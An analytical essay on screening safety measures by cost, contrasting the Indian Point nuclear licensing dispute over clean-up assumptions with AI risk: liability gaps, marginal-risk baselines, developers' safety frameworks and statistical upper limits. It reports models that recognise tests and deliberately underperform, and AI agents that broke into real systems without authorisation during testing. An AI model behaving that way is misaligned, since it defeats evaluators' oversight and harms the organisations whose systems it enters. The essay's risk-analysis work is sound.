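Entergy had used MACCS2, the software that most licence-renewal applicants use to estimate off-site losses. Entergy copied all but three of its decontamination inputs from Sample Problem A, an example in the user guide, and adjusted them for inflation between 1986 and 2005. Those values came mainly from a study of Surry, a plant in rural Virginia.

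The two sides disagreed most about time. "Light" decontamination here means work that cuts the radiation dose to a third, and "heavy" decontamination cuts it to a fifteenth.

| Decontamination time | Entergy | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Light | 60 days | 1 to 15 years |
| Heavy | 120 days | 2 to 30 years |

Longer clean-ups cost more partly because people cannot use their property in the meantime. New York's expert, François Lemay, calculated that clean-up times of one and two years would more than double the off-site economic cost, with Entergy's other inputs unchanged. With a full set of inputs chosen for the area, the cost could be up to seven times as high.

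In the Nuclear Energy Institute's example, those multiples would raise the maximum benefit from $880,922 to about $1.33 million if off-site economic losses doubled, and to about $3.6 million if they were seven times as large. The real figures for Indian Point would be different, but a change of this size could reverse many rejections.

Entergy (2012) defended its analysis in a statement to the licensing board, the panel that heard the case. The company's witnesses relied largely on precedent, pointing out that the 60-day and 120-day figures matched those in NUREG-1150, a 1990 NRC study of five plants. NRC staff supported the company and described its decontamination costs as consistent with those in analyses they had accepted for other plants.

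Precedent is weak support for the clean-up times if every plant has copied the same mistake. When the board asked what the times were based on, one of Entergy's witnesses conceded that NUREG-1150 did not discuss them much. The evidence was simply that "they selected the 60 days and the 120 days." New York traced the figures to a contractor's 1984 report, in which clean-up took 90 days on average. New York's experts calculated that the same assumptions would require 1.5 million workers around Indian Point, or about one for every 11 residents.

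The decontamination costs had an even weaker basis. They came from a paper that the 1990 study cited as "to be published". According to the State of New York, that paper was never published and no copy survives.

In November 2013 the board ruled for Entergy and the NRC staff. It found the analysis specific enough to the site because the software calculated the main costs by multiplying amounts per resident by the actual local population. It also accepted that the NRC had been examining decontamination times for more than 37 years. New York replied that the earliest work concerned nuclear weapons, and that nobody had reviewed the times since 1984.

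New York had the better argument on costs per resident. Multiplying by the local population accounts for the number of people near Indian Point but not for the buildings they live and work in. Decontaminating a city of high-rises may cost far more per person than decontaminating farms and small towns. The state also pointed out that the NRC had once commissioned a case study of accident costs at Indian Point, which the board did not mention.

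New York's estimates were very uncertain, since the top of each range was 15 times the bottom. That is a serious weakness in a full cost-benefit analysis, which needs a best estimate, but analysts screening measures need the high end unless they can show that it is very unlikely. The board was instead deciding whether Entergy's method was reasonable under environmental law. A single set of average inputs might meet that standard and still be too low for rejecting measures at the first stage.

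In December 2013 New York asked the board to reopen the case. The state had learned that NRC staff assumed 365 days for decontamination in a study of a spent-fuel pool accident, although they had defended 60 and 120 days as their consistent practice. Two months later New York petitioned the commissioners.

The commissioners reversed the board's ruling on 4 May 2016, the date given in the NRC's *Commission Orders for 2016*. They told the staff to re-evaluate parts of the analysis, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC calls for re-evaluation of Indian Point data*. New York's attorney general, Eric Schneiderman, claimed a broader victory. In Long Island Exchange's *A.G. Schneiderman Applauds Major Decision by Federal NRC Commissioners to Require Re-Analysis*, he said the commissioners had agreed that Entergy and the staff "systematically undercounted" the costs of severe accidents.

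The account from the Union of Concerned Scientists, itself a critic of the NRC, suggests a narrower decision, made because the original analysis was missing. Nobody can check a figure whose source is missing, but that does not show the figure is too low.

The reversal changed the inputs but apparently not the list of worthwhile measures. Entergy had already identified 22 cost-beneficial measures in 2009, when it redid its analysis to correct errors in its wind data. Vitale reported for the company that the new runs, which assumed longer and more expensive clean-ups, added none. This suggests, though less strongly than it may seem, that the original inputs had not led Entergy to miss worthwhile measures.

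Because of the early closure, the new runs covered only 10 or 11 years of extra operation. At a 7% discount rate, the shorter period alone reduces the present value of a constant yearly risk by about 30%. The NRC's final review, published in April 2018, also included revised engineering estimates of the measures' costs, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of the clean-up inputs.

The new runs also produced estimates well below New York's. Their one-year maximum for heavy decontamination was half the low end of the state's range.

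## Whose losses count, and compared with what

Nuclear analysts have conventions for most of the choices that define their baseline. They count accidents at one site, losses within about 50 miles, and the years left on the licence. AI developers have no such conventions. Before estimating any probability, an analyst has to decide whose losses to count, which systems to include, what period to cover and which safeguards to treat as already working. The analyst also has to make an assumption about what other developers would do if the developer being assessed held back. Different choices can produce limits a hundredfold apart, even when analysts agree on every probability.

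### Private and social losses

Suppose a firm with $10 billion in assets runs a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in harm. (All figures in this example are invented.) Society's expected loss is

1% × $1 trillion = $10 billion

The firm cannot lose more than it owns, so its own expected loss is at most

1% × $10 billion = $100 million

A safeguard that costs $500 million fails the firm's screen even if it works perfectly. The same safeguard would break even for society if it cut the probability of disaster from 1% to 0.95%. The firm has applied the rule correctly to its own money, but its rejection is no evidence that the safeguard is a bad investment for everyone else.

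The firm also has no financial reason to make a disaster smaller unless it can bring the loss below $10 billion. A measure that reduced the harm from $1 trillion to $100 billion would be worth $9 billion to society but nothing to the shareholders, who would lose everything either way.

Liability and insurance rules change the firm's limit, though not always by much:

| Rule | Most the firm could expect to lose |
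|---|---|
| Full liability, no insurance | $100 million |
| Damages capped at $1 billion | $10 million |
| Compulsory $50 billion insurance, with a premium that reflects the firm's safeguards | $600 million |
| The same insurance with a flat premium | $100 million, plus a premium that safeguards cannot reduce |

The $600 million is a fair premium of $500 million (1% of $50 billion) plus the firm's own $100 million. At that limit the $500 million safeguard passes, but only because the insurer would stop charging for a risk that no longer existed. Even under this rule, 94% of society's expected loss stays outside the firm's accounts. Higher damages alone would make no difference, because the firm is already bankrupt at $10 billion.

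Fines can be smaller still. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that California's SB-53 allows penalties of up to $1 million for each violation of a large developer's own published safety framework. A penalty of that size would barely change the limit of the firm in the example.

CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, recommends policies that make firms themselves bear the costs and receive the benefits of AI safety. Experts have doubted that governments will manage to do this. For *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) asked 24 US specialists to assess 11 categories of legal and policy measures. The specialists had little confidence in most of them and became more sceptical over three rounds. They rated voluntary standards and incentives to disclose risks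 highest. The panel met in early 2025, so its views may be out of date.

Until someone closes the gap, analysts should calculate both limits and label them. A company may reasonably want to know what a safeguard is worth to its shareholders, but deciding whether society should go without the safeguard requires the social limit. In *Risk Tiers*, Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) argue that governments and public deliberation should settle how much risk is acceptable, partly because competition pushes companies to cut corners.

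### What people could do anyway

Even the social limit depends on a comparison. Marginal risk is the harm a system adds to what people could do without it. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), lists several baselines a developer might use: human performance, the models of an earlier year, the company's own previous model, or a competitor's current one.

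*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* narrows the choice of baseline to two. A pre-AI baseline assumes older technology, such as that of 2023, while a post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. The paper reviews safety policies and finds that developers are inconsistent about which baseline they mean.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that AI-assisted fraud would cause $20 million of expected harm a year with 2023 tools and $100 million with the models now on sale. A new model without a safeguard would raise the total to $108 million, and the safeguard would cost $30 million a year. The safeguard passes the screen against the pre-AI baseline, because the increase in harm is $88 million, but fails against the post-AI baseline, because the new model adds only $8 million.

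For a developer acting alone, $8 million is the right figure, because a perfect safeguard on the new model would leave the other models on sale and $100 million of harm would remain. The best argument for using marginal risk is that it isolates what the decision changes, as the definition of averted harm requires. Marginal risk is also easier to measure. Williams and colleagues point out that catastrophes are too rare to provide good evidence on total risk, but relative comparisons can still be meaningful when the absolute probabilities are uncertain.

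The argument is especially strong for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), a release that only replicates cheap, accessible capabilities adds very little risk.

But a rival's dangerous model makes a safeguard redundant only for some kinds of harm. If a chatbot gives bad medical advice to one user in a million, a developer with 50 million users harms about 50 of them, however careless its competitors are. Safeguards against loss of control may not be redundant either. In an example from Williams and colleagues, one risky model carries a 1% chance of a loss-of-control event, and a second could double that chance.

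Substitution seems most plausible for deliberate misuse, since a criminal who meets a refusal can turn to another model. But the harm stays the same only if the criminal knows about the other model, can switch to it easily, and gains nothing from using the two together. Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold. Since a screen needs a high estimate of harm, analysts should assume that criminals would not switch unless there is evidence that they would. In the fraud example, this assumption could put the limit well above $8 million.

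### When every developer points to the others

Suppose three developers sell equally capable models, and attackers need only one that lacks a safeguard. Expected harm is $90 million if any of the three models is unprotected and zero if all are protected. A safeguard costs each developer $10 million. Acting alone, each developer finds that its own safeguard would avert nothing, because the attackers would use another model. All three reject it, even though protecting all three models would cost $30 million and avert $90 million in expected harm.

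The rule for packages requires a comparison with the whole baseline, but each developer used its marginal harm instead. Each $10 million safeguard passes easily when compared with the whole $90 million baseline.

A reader of *marginal risk is bs*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, worked through a more extreme case. Each of three developers has an 80% chance of building an AI capable of killing everyone, and whichever gets there first has only a 10% chance of having made it safe. The probability of catastrophe is

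(1 − 0.2³) × 0.9 = 89.28%

With two developers the risk would be 86.4%, so the third adds only 2.88 percentage points. The reader offered this as a correction to the essay, which had assumed that each developer's share would be roughly the total divided by the number of developers. The correction is right and strengthens the essay's complaint. Each of the three could truthfully claim to add only 2.88 points, and those claims total 8.64 points, which leaves about nine tenths of the risk unattributed.

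The essay also argues that finding an equally careless laboratory would not excuse one with a 1% monthly chance of starting a pandemic. It adds that developers can get past any limit on marginal risk by taking smaller steps, and that if ten companies each raise the risk by 1% in a month, together they raise it by 10%.

Courts have faced a similar problem. In an analogy from Williams and colleagues, a worker spends time at five asbestos mines, and exposure at any two is enough to cause mesothelioma, a cancer. Each mine could argue that its own precautions would have made no difference, but some jurisdictions would still hold all five liable.

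European transport regulators also use relative comparisons, but with a safer baseline. Under a principle called GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good", a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art. Comparing a model with its least protected rival instead lets the most careless company set the standard.

As a compromise, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes comparing a model with standard tools such as internet search, but not with every model on the market, because some widely available ones already lack adequate safeguards. This keeps the baseline from gradually rising, but it can overstate how much harm one developer could avert alone.

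A screen can avoid the dilemma by using two limits: the most harm a safeguard could avert if the developer adopts it alone, and the most it could avert if every relevant developer adopts it. The screen can reject a safeguard that costs more than the second limit. A safeguard that costs more than the first limit but not the second belongs on a list of proposals for a joint standard or regulation. The $10 million safeguard in the three-developer example would go on that list.

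### Rivals' safeguards in current frameworks

Most leading developers leave themselves some room to take competitors into account. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the 13 organisations with published safety frameworks referred to marginal risk relative to competitors, explicitly or implicitly. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy. The other five had these provisions in October 2025:

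| Developer | How other models affect its assessment |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | It may lower safeguards if a rival releases a highly capable system without comparable ones |
| Google DeepMind | It may adjust security levels if public models with weaker security have similar capabilities |
| Meta | A model reaches the "critical" threshold only if a threat scenario would not occur without it |
| Microsoft | It considers the capability a model adds to current tools, including open-weight models |
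| Amazon | It looks for help beyond public research and existing tools, which may include other models |

Taken literally, Meta's test has the flaw of the three-developer example. Two equally dangerous models would each keep the other below the threshold.

OpenAI's conditions are that it must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and stay more protective than the rival. The company was still applying the framework in August 2026, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The conditions would slow a decline in standards, but the minimum standard still depends on the least protective competitor, and a developer can rarely see all of a competitor's safeguards. Stelling and colleagues also found that all 12 of the companies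 they assessed scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would tolerate. Outsiders will struggle to notice when a company has relaxed its risk tolerance if it never stated one.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from 8 July, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic does not commit to following the industry recommendations on its own, so how much it promises to do about the danger depends partly on its rivals. Its measure of the danger does not. For its threshold on novel chemical and biological weapons, the policy suggests a comparison with a world that has only the best models of 2023, so a rival's release would not make a new model look less capable.

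Anthropic defends the change by arguing that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful would set the pace. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* adds that the old policy gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because burdensome measures or even a pause would follow. Critics were unconvinced. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post defending the rewrite, called the move from an unconditional policy to a conditional one "massive". Anthropic (2026) later clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit.

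Withdrawing a model can increase total harm. Suppose a model carries $40 million of expected harm, and its customers would move to a rival whose weaker safeguards raise that to $60 million. Withdrawal would then add $20 million of harm. But that estimate comes from a company that profits from staying in the market. The Limerick staff similarly relied on figures from the utility that would have had to pay. For a screen, analysts should assume the most favourable plausible response, in which customers do not switch and rivals perhaps slow down as well.

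When a developer withholds a system, the benefits that people lose should count as a cost. Caputo and colleagues want risk managers to consider these benefits but warn that they are even harder to measure than the risks. A minimum cost estimate should therefore include only the lost benefits that analysts can be confident about.

### How long a restriction lasts

The choice of period matters most for measures that keep a capability away from dangerous users. In the RAND report *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, Sytsma (2026) models why such measures weaken even when policy stays the same. In the model, each actor weighs the value of a capability against the cost of acquiring it. Once a leading developer has demonstrated the capability, better hardware, more efficient algorithms and spreading knowledge make it cheaper to reproduce. More actors then find it worth acquiring, so the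 authorities have more of them to monitor, and enforcement may eventually cost more than they can sustain.

Export controls and rules on access to cloud computing raise the cost of acquisition, which buys time. If the cost falls at a steady rate,

delay = halving time × log₂(factor by which the restriction raises the cost)

Suppose reproducing a capability costs $80 million today and the cost halves every year. (These figures are invented, not Sytsma's.) A criminal group willing to pay up to $10 million can afford it in three years. If a restriction doubles the cost, the group has to wait four years.

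If the group would then cause $20 million of expected harm a year, the baseline over ten years is $140 million before discounting. The restriction averts only $20 million of it. A restriction costing $50 million would therefore pass when compared with the whole baseline, even though it costs more than the harm it averts on these assumptions. If the cost of the capability halved only every two years and the restriction quadrupled that cost, the restriction would delay the group by four years, from year six to year ten, and avert $80 million. Analysts who want to reject a restriction for being temporary should therefore use the longest delay they consider plausible.

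Today, the restriction would also deter only actors willing to pay between $80 million and $160 million. A government willing to pay $1 billion would go ahead regardless.

Sytsma advises spending the time on defences further along the pathway, especially controls on the other inputs an attacker needs, which may stay scarce after the models have spread. In the example, if such defences were fully effective from year four, the group could do harm only in the year before. The one-year restriction would then remove the entire remaining baseline.

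Falling costs also change how much harm a developer's own safeguards can avert. If rivals will match a model within a year, a safeguard that only its developer uses may avert much less misuse after that. The harm from a model can also grow after release, as people find better tools for it or new ways around its safeguards, so a measure that failed the screen at release may pass a year later. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* calls for new tests whenever training, tools or the form of release changes materially, and Caputo and colleagues would also reassess released systems when a skilled new attacker appears.

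## Putting an upper limit on probability and severity

Once analysts have decided whose losses count and what to compare them with, they need an upper limit on the baseline, which is a figure that the expected harm is very unlikely to exceed. This limit differs from both the worst possible loss and a high percentile of the possible losses.

The hypothetical company with the $40 million baseline faces a 1% chance of losing $3 billion and a 10% chance of losing $100 million. If analysts compared a safeguard's cost with the $3 billion worst case, a $2 billion safeguard would pass, even though it could avert only $40 million in losses on average.

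A percentile can also set the limit too low. Suppose the company faced only the 1% chance of a $3 billion loss. It would lose nothing 99% of the time, so the 95th percentile of its losses would be zero, but its expected harm would be $30 million. An analyst who used the 95th percentile as the limit would reject every safeguard that cost anything.

Analysts can set a safe upper limit on expected loss by multiplying an upper limit on the probability of a loss by an upper limit on its size. For the original company, this gives 11% × $3 billion = $330 million, which is more than eight times too high. Analysts can tighten the limit by sorting losses into bands, multiplying the probability of each band by the largest loss in it, and adding the results. With one band for losses up to $100 million and another for losses between $100 million and $3 billion, the limit falls to $40 million.

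The probabilities are the hard part to estimate. Analysts can use past events, expert judgement, or a model of how the harm would happen.

### What a clean record shows

Suppose a developer runs n independent tests of a system, each with the same unknown probability p of a harmful event, and nothing harmful happens. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

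(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 = −2.996

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if an analyst checks n rejections and finds no mistakes, they can be about 95% confident that the true mistake rate is below 3/n. Showing that fewer than 0.5% of rejections are mistakes therefore takes about 600 checks that find no mistakes. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits the underlying bound to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

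The rule of three slightly overestimates the upper limit, which suits a screen. For example, *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), which proposes a protocol for evaluating AI systems, reports no false admissions among 20 components. It calculates an exact upper limit of 13.9% on the false admission rate, while the rule of three gives 15%.

Small samples also err in the safe direction, because fewer tests mean a higher limit and therefore fewer rejections. But the limit may be too high to reject anything. A clean run through 520 harmful prompts, the size of a common test set called AdvBench, gives a limit of 0.57%. If a system received a million similar prompts a day, it could still give 5,700 harmful answers a day. At $100 of harm each, the limit would be about $210 million a year. (The traffic and the $100 are invented.)

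Clean tests are weak evidence about rare harms. Kaur calculates how much a clean record should lower the odds that harm occurs at a dangerous rate rather than at half that rate. If the dangerous rate is 1%, 520 clean prompts cut those odds by a factor of about 14. If it is 0.1%, they cut the odds by a factor of only 1.3. If it is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 clean prompts would not halve the odds.

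Calendar time provides even weaker evidence. If catastrophes occur at a constant yearly rate, the upper limit on that rate after T years without one is 3/T. Four years without a catastrophe therefore cannot rule out a rate of 0.75 a year.

### When a zero count ends

The rule of three assumes that every trial has the same probability of harm, including the future trials to which analysts apply the limit. Kaur adds that test inputs must resemble real use, and that good results must come from a safe system, not one that has only learned to pass the tests. Some models can recognise a test and deliberately underperform, so a model that causes no harm in tests may still cause harm in ordinary use.

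New capabilities also break the assumption. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) collects results from a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. The last column of this table shows the results of applying the exact version of the calculation above to the paper's counts.

| Model | Release | Complete attacks | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 0 of 15 | 18% |
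| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 0 of 10 | 26% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | 0 of 10 | 26% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 2 of 10 | 51% |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 6 of 10 | 85% |

Anterola and colleagues list the success probability of the first three models as below 5%, but 10 or 15 failures per model are too few to support a limit that low. Pooling all 35 failures would give a limit of about 8%. That limit was valid for the older models but useless for predicting how the next one would perform. At an 8% success rate, the chance of six or more successes in ten attempts is less than 1 in 10,000, yet Mythos Preview managed it only two months after Opus 4.6.

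Something similar happened on real networks. According to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* (2026), roughly 700 OpenAI agents took part in a July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, an AI development platform, during a cybersecurity test that was supposed to be contained. Google, Meta and Anthropic have also acknowledged that their models entered real systems without authorisation during research or testing.

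Suppose OpenAI had logged 3,000 test runs (an invented number) before the July attack without a known break-in. The rule of three would have given an upper limit of one break-in per 1,000 runs. But IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that the attack mainly involved an internal research model with reduced safeguards. Runs of earlier, better-protected models would therefore not have been comparable.

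The zero might also have been wrong. By 26 September OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations that its models might have affected their systems. Prokerala's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026) reports that roughly 50 petabytes of data were under review, which OpenAI expected to take months. In October, India's cybersecurity agency announced that AI models under test had broken into Indian organisations' live systems and read confidential records. According to The Straits Times' *Rogue AI agents broke into Indian firms’ live systems, government says* (2026), none of the organisations had noticed the intrusions until the AI companies reported them.

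More cases emerged when California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the company had admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). IBTimes UK reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents and cautions that the larger figure does not mean 80 successful attacks. No court has tested the allegations, and OpenAI objects that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI company has found.

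Analysts can allow for missing reports. If observers learn of only a fraction d of events, a record with no known events gives

p ≈ 3/(n × d)

If California's figures are right, an outsider who relied on public disclosures would have seen about a third of the incidents, so d would be about one third and the limit would triple. An analyst with no idea how many events go unnoticed cannot use a zero count to set a limit.

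Most of these figures also lack a denominator. Eighty incidents would be alarming in 1,000 runs but a very low rate in ten million. One exception is a UK AI Security Institute study in which agents took unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs (Cross, 2026, *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026*). That is a rate of about 8%, with a 95% upper limit between 13% and 14%, for agents and tests like those in the study.

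Counts are a poor guide to severity. OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack the worst case it had found so far, and Hugging Face said the agents accessed only five customer datasets. Neither fact puts an upper limit on the damage from the next break-in, which might be at a hospital or a bank.

### What experts believe

When events are too rare to count, analysts can ask experts. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and revise their answers. Over three rounds in late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 AI risks. In the study, a catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses.

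The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if organisations and governments continued their existing practices. AI systems with dangerous capabilities had the highest estimate, at 21.5%. With practical safeguards in place, five risks still exceeded 10% and all 24 exceeded 5%.

The smallest financial loss that counts as a catastrophe is $100 billion, so multiplying that by 21.5% to get $21.5 billion does not give an upper limit. A larger catastrophe would cost more, and lesser harms would add to the total. If catastrophes had been defined by financial loss alone, $21.5 billion would have been a lower limit.

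The panel's 95% confidence interval, from 16.9% to 26.4%, is no better a source for an upper limit, because it describes uncertainty about the average opinion of experts like these, who could all be wrong in the same direction. Saeri and colleagues say that their figures summarise belief and are not calibrated frequencies.

Other published probabilities differ even more, partly because they answer different questions.

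| Whose estimate | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasters in a tournament | Human extinction from AI this century | About 3% |
| 1,321 AI researchers | Human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| 241 AI language models | The same | Median 10% |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | Something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilisation | 10–25% |
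| Yoshua Bengio, AI researcher | A catastrophic outcome | 20% |
| Audience at a Harvard event | Human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | Mean 50.5% |
| AI Futures Project, in a worked example | Loss of control during an 18-month surge in AI capabilities | 75% |

The tournament figure comes from Saeri and colleagues. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) compares the researchers with the language models. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Amodei and Bengio. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes the Harvard result partly to an audience that chose to attend. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) uses the 75% in an economic model as a conditional scenario, with 25% as a lower alternative.

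The assumed starting probability of catastrophe affects a measure's estimated benefit as well as the upper limit. In Gan's model, moving computing power from customers to safety research cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, a fall of 24 percentage points. If the probability starts at 25%, the same policy cuts it to 14%, a fall of only 11 points.

Even when the AI researchers answered the same question, they disagreed widely, with the middle 90% of answers ranging from 0% to 70%. If a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion (an invented figure), the expected harm is $50 billion using the median answer of 5%, $162 billion using the mean of 16.2%, and $700 billion using the top of that range. A $100 billion programme would therefore fail the screen using the median but pass using the mean. The mean is the better starting point because expected harm is an average, and the median ignores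 how high the highest answers are.

The language models' answers were much closer together, with 90% between 3.5% and 15.8%. Kauk warns against treating this as independent confirmation, since the models are probably repeating published surveys from their training data. An analyst who asked several AI systems for an upper limit could easily mistake such agreement for precision.

Experts' estimates would be more useful if analysts asked narrower questions. A developer needs the probability of a particular harm from one system, over a stated period, with existing safeguards in place. Analysts should ask each expert directly for a figure that has only a small chance of being too low. They should also include some questions with known answers to find out which experts give ranges that are too narrow. If careful experts still disagree by a factor of ten, analysts should use the high end of the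 estimates in the screen, as with the clean-up times at Indian Point.

### Building an estimate from attempts and successes

Analysts can also split a pathway into steps and estimate each one. In July 2026 Anterola and colleagues published such a model for cyberattacks:

expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

For theft of login details, they start from 80 million attempts a year and assume that a model as capable as Mythos Preview, available to the public, would add 20% more. If 12% of the extra attempts succeed and each success costs $10,000, the added harm is

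80 million × 20% × 12% × $10,000 = $19.2 billion a year

Anterola and colleagues repeat this for nine other kinds of attack, from commodity malware to disruption of critical infrastructure, and get a total of $67.9 billion a year. About 73% of it comes from simple, high-volume attacks such as phishing. They chose the starting volumes to make the harm without AI add up to $500 billion a year, an outside estimate of global cybercrime costs, so those volumes are not independent evidence.

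They want to know whether public release would add more than about $1 billion of harm a year. A low estimate is cautious here, because if even that exceeds $1 billion, the actual harm should too. They therefore consider it conservative to assume that extra attempts would be a fixed fraction of today's, since autonomous systems might launch far more.

This caution is unsuited to a screen because a deliberately low figure could cause analysts to reject a worthwhile safeguard. Elsewhere, Anterola and colleagues call the $67.9 billion figure an upper bound because it ignores the use of AI to defend against attacks. It is an upper bound only if their other assumptions are right, including the one about volume.

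Recalculating the total from their published inputs shows how far each assumption could move it.

| Change to one assumption | Added harm per year |
|---|---|
| None | $67.9 billion |
| Defensive AI cancels half of the added harm from simple attacks | $43.1 billion |
| Attacks on large companies succeed 8.4% of the time, not 60% | $52.4 billion |
| Attacks on large companies succeed 85% of the time | $75.4 billion |
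| Cybercrime without AI costs $1 trillion a year, not $500 billion | $135.8 billion |
| Existing attackers also gain the higher success rates | $164 billion |
| AI adds ten times as many extra attempts | $679 billion |

The 60% success rate comes from Mythos Preview, which completed six attacks in ten. The 8.4% comes from multiplying estimates for each stage of an attack, such as getting in and moving through the network. Anterola and colleagues do not resolve this sevenfold difference, but it affects the total less than its size suggests because attacks on large companies account for only about a quarter of that total.

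Leaving out existing attackers matters more. The model assumes that AI-assisted attempts succeed more often than ordinary ones, except in the most sophisticated attacks, but it applies the higher success rates only to the extra attempts. Criminals who already send phishing messages could use the same tools. Applying the higher rates to existing attackers' attempts too raises the total to about $164 billion.

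The last row is only an illustration, since nobody knows how many attacks autonomous systems might launch. The number of attacks has no obvious ceiling, and the total rises in direct proportion to it. The model therefore gives no upper limit unless an analyst can find some constraint, which might be the money criminals can spend on computing, the number of vulnerable targets or the speed at which criminals can collect payments.

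The estimates for restricted access would be especially risky to use. Anterola and colleagues calculate that limiting the model to vetted customers would cut the added harm to about $320 million a year, so a further safeguard costing $500 million would fail the screen. But they describe the figures behind that reduction as their own uncited assumptions, which only an audit could confirm. For biological weapons, they judge the evidence too limited to estimate total harm, and they give no number of attacks or casualties per attack. Someone screening a safeguard against biological weapons would have to find an upper limit on harm elsewhere or let the safeguard pass.

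### Percentiles that are too low or too high

Anterola and colleagues use a single figure for each input. A fuller model would give each input a range and calculate a distribution for the expected harm. Analysts might then take the 95th percentile as their upper limit, but when the uncertainty is very wide, that percentile can be lower than the mean.

The lognormal distribution, a common choice for quantities that could be wrong by a large factor, shows how. Its logarithm follows a normal, bell-shaped curve with standard deviation σ (sigma), so a larger σ means wider uncertainty. If the median is 1,

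mean = exp(σ²/2)

95th percentile = exp(1.645σ)

If σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm, the mean of a lognormal distribution is higher than its 95th percentile when σ²/2 exceeds 1.645σ, or when σ is above 3.29. At σ = 4, the mean is about 2,981 times the median, while the 95th percentile is only about 720 times the median. An analyst who used the 95th percentile as an upper limit would set it at less than a quarter of the mean.

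A σ of 3.29 is very wide, with a 95th percentile about 224 times the median, but multiplying several uncertain inputs can produce a spread that large. Suppose the number of attempts, the chance of success and the harm per success each have a σ of 2, which puts each one's 95th percentile at about 27 times its median. (This is only an approximation, because a chance of success cannot exceed 100%.) If the three are independent, their product has a σ of 2 × √3 = 3.46. Its 95th percentile is about 298 times the median, and its mean is about 403 times the median. The multiplier of two to five that nuclear analysts use for uncertainty would be far too small here.

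Analysts should therefore calculate both figures and never set the limit below the mean. They should still be suspicious of a mean that depends mostly on the last few percent of the distribution, where they have the least evidence.

Multiplying cautious figures together can set the upper limit far too high. If three independent lognormal inputs each have a median of 1 and a σ of 1, the 95th percentile of each is 5.18, and multiplying those three values gives 139. But all three inputs are unlikely to be that high at once, so the 95th percentile of their product is only 17. The product's mean is 4.5.

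If the units are millions of dollars, a $50 million safeguard would pass against the limit of $139 million, even though it costs nearly three times the 95th percentile and more than ten times the mean. Combining cautious limits this way does not cause false rejections, but it can make the screen too weak to be useful. Analysts can avoid this problem by running a simulation that draws a value for each input and multiplies them, many thousands of times, and then calculating the mean and percentiles of the results.

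The simulation must allow for inputs that rise together. A more capable AI system might attract more attackers, help more of them succeed and increase the damage each one does. If the three inputs were perfectly correlated, the 95th percentile of their product would be 139, and its mean would be 90. Treating related inputs as independent could cut the limit by a factor of eight and cause false rejections. When analysts do not know how closely the inputs are related, the higher limit is safer.

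### When the average may have no limit

A distribution is heavy-tailed when extreme outcomes are likely enough to account for much of its average. Suppose every accident of some kind costs at least $1 million, and the chance that it costs more than x is

√($1 million / x)

In this hypothetical distribution, an accident has a 10% chance of costing more than $100 million, a 1% chance of costing more than $10 billion, and so on. The average loss is infinite because each larger band of losses adds more to the total than the one before. It becomes finite only if the analyst sets a largest possible loss.

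| Largest possible loss | Average loss per accident |
|---|---|
| $10 billion | About $200 million |
| $1 trillion | About $2 billion |
| $100 trillion | About $20 billion |

If one such accident were certain, a $5 billion safeguard would fail the screen with a cap of $1 trillion and pass with a cap of $100 trillion. No realistic number of past accidents could settle which cap is right. In the cyberattack model, the most harmful single successful attack does $10 billion of harm, so using that model to screen a safeguard against a larger disaster would leave out the harm the safeguard was meant to prevent.

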